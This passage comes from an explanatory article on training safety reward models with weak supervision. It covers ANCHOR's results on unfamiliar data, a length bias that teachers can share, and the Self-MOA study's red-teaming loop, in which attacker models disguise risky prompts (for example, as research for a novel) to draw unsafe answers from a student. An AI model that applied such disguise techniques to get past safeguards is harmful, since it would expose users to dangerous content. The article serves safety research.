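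ANCHOR cut the average gap on unfamiliar data from 6.37 to 5.45 points. Its regularizer removed most of the part due to weak labels, which fell from 1.15 to 0.23, but could not make up for what the dataset lacked. The benefits were uneven. ANCHOR raised the Llama student's transfer from HelpSteer3 to the helpful half of HH-RLHF by 6.7 points, but lowered the Qwen student's by 2.6 points, which put that student below its weak teacher. Averaging the published accuracies by category gives a gain of about 1.6 points for the helpfulness transfers and 0.3 points for the harmlessness ones, and the latter is within the variation between runs. These are accuracies of reward models, and a better score does not guarantee that an assistant trained on the reward model would behave more safely.

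A second teacher trained on the same dataset would add little here, because most of the gap remains even with perfect labels from that dataset. A teacher trained on another dataset could add much more. On the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the weak Llama teacher trained on that data was right 69.5% of the time, while the one trained on HelpSteer3 was right 53.0% of the time. The student would need training prompts from both datasets, and the aggregation rule would have to favour the more reliable teacher on each.

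That is harder when teachers have to label unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, a student trained by plain weak-to-strong methods did worse than its teacher. Teachers that look alike on familiar data can differ widely on new data, so comparing several near-identical teachers could show a developer that a batch of prompts is unlike their training data.

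Teachers trained on different datasets will still agree on wrong answers if they share a bias. In all three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one in only 34% to 43% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would be right more often than not on each. Three teachers, one from each dataset, might therefore learn that shorter answers are safer and all vote for a brief dangerous reply over a careful explanation of the danger.

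### Two judges and an automated attacker

Attacking the student during training is a more direct way to find unsafe behaviour. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* with Self-MOA, a method that uses one judge for safety and another for helpfulness. The supervision was "weak" because models, not people, provided it. The judges had 8 and 13 billion parameters and the students only 1 to 2 billion, so this was not weak-to-strong training, but it does show what two specialist judges can do together.

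Saha and colleagues first fine-tuned each student on about 15,600 harmful questions and answers to remove its existing safety training. They then ran 15 rounds of a loop:

1. One model writes variations on a set of risky prompts, and another disguises their intent, for example by presenting a request as research for a novel.
2. The student answers each prompt several times, and the two judges score every answer.
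3. Prompts that drew an answer both unsafe and helpful become training data for the two attacking models.
4. The algorithm pairs answers that scored high for helpfulness with answers that scored low, and records the safety scores of both.
5. Once about 1,000 pairs have accumulated, the student trains on them.

Saha and colleagues set the weights at 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for helpfulness. The training method, MODPO, is a version of DPO for several objectives. In its original form, MODPO divides the expression inside σ by the helpfulness weight, but dividing by 0.01 made the updates too large, so Saha and colleagues removed the division. Their printed loss for a pair is

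$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,D-0.99\,(S_w-S_l)\,]\big)$$

Here D is how much training has raised the log-probability of the more helpful answer relative to the less helpful one, and S_w and S_l are their respective safety scores. Removing the weight of 0.01 makes helpfulness count a hundred times more than in the original formula.

Suppose β is 1, safety scores run from 0 to 1, and training has just begun, so D is zero. The loss pushes D up with a strength of 0.73 if the more helpful answer is also the safe one, and still pushes it up with a strength of 0.27 if the more helpful answer is dangerous. The original division would have made the second push almost zero. As printed, then, the loss slows learning from dangerous answers but never reverses it, and the ratio of 99 to 1 overstates the priority of safety. The safety gains may partly depend on the helpfulness judge giving good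 marks to safe answers.

Two other models scored the results. The table compares Self-MOA with the students after their safety training was removed, and with students trained by MODPO on about 70,000 human-labelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data than MODPO.

| Test prompts | Safety, against the starting model | Helpfulness, against the starting model | Safety, against training on human labels | Helpfulness, against training on human labels |
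|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | +41.2% | −9.4% | +17.1% | −6.8% |
| Ordinary safe requests | not reported | −4.1% | not reported | +0.7% |
| SALAD-Bench, a broad safety test | +35.0% | +0.3% | +12.3% | +7.5% |

The starting model's safety training had been deliberately undone, which made large gains over it easier to achieve. Saha and colleagues did not compare the students' safety with that of the models as originally released.

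A drop in helpfulness on attacks is partly desirable, since a model that obeys a harmful request scores well for helpfulness. The 4.1% drop on ordinary requests is undesirable, though the students trained on human labels lost slightly more (4.8%). Saha and colleagues don't report how often the students refused. They list the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest among their test sets, but they name only two other sets when they describe results for safe requests. So it is unclear whether the students would refuse to help the locked-out tenant.

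People also rated the answers to 30 prompts per model, with one annotator for each answer. On a scale where 3 means minor safety concerns and 4 means mostly safe, the students averaged 2.57 before training, 3.50 after Self-MOA and 3.24 after training on human labels. Self-MOA's lead over human labels came entirely from Gemma 2; without that model, Self-MOA averaged 3.60 and human labels 3.61. Even after completing every round of the loop, the students still gave answers that people considered somewhat unsafe.

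The safety judge can penalise answers that a helpfulness score alone might reward, such as detailed instructions for a crime. But the loop can find only the failures that this one judge recognises. If it rates a harmful answer as safe, the prompt doesn't count as a successful attack, so the attacking models don't learn to write similar prompts. The answer may even become the preferred one in a training pair, and further rounds would then reinforce the mistake. A second safety judge from another developer could flag some of these answers if it doesn't miss the same ones. It would also flag some safe answers, so the designer would have to check whether the student had started refusing ordinary requests more often.
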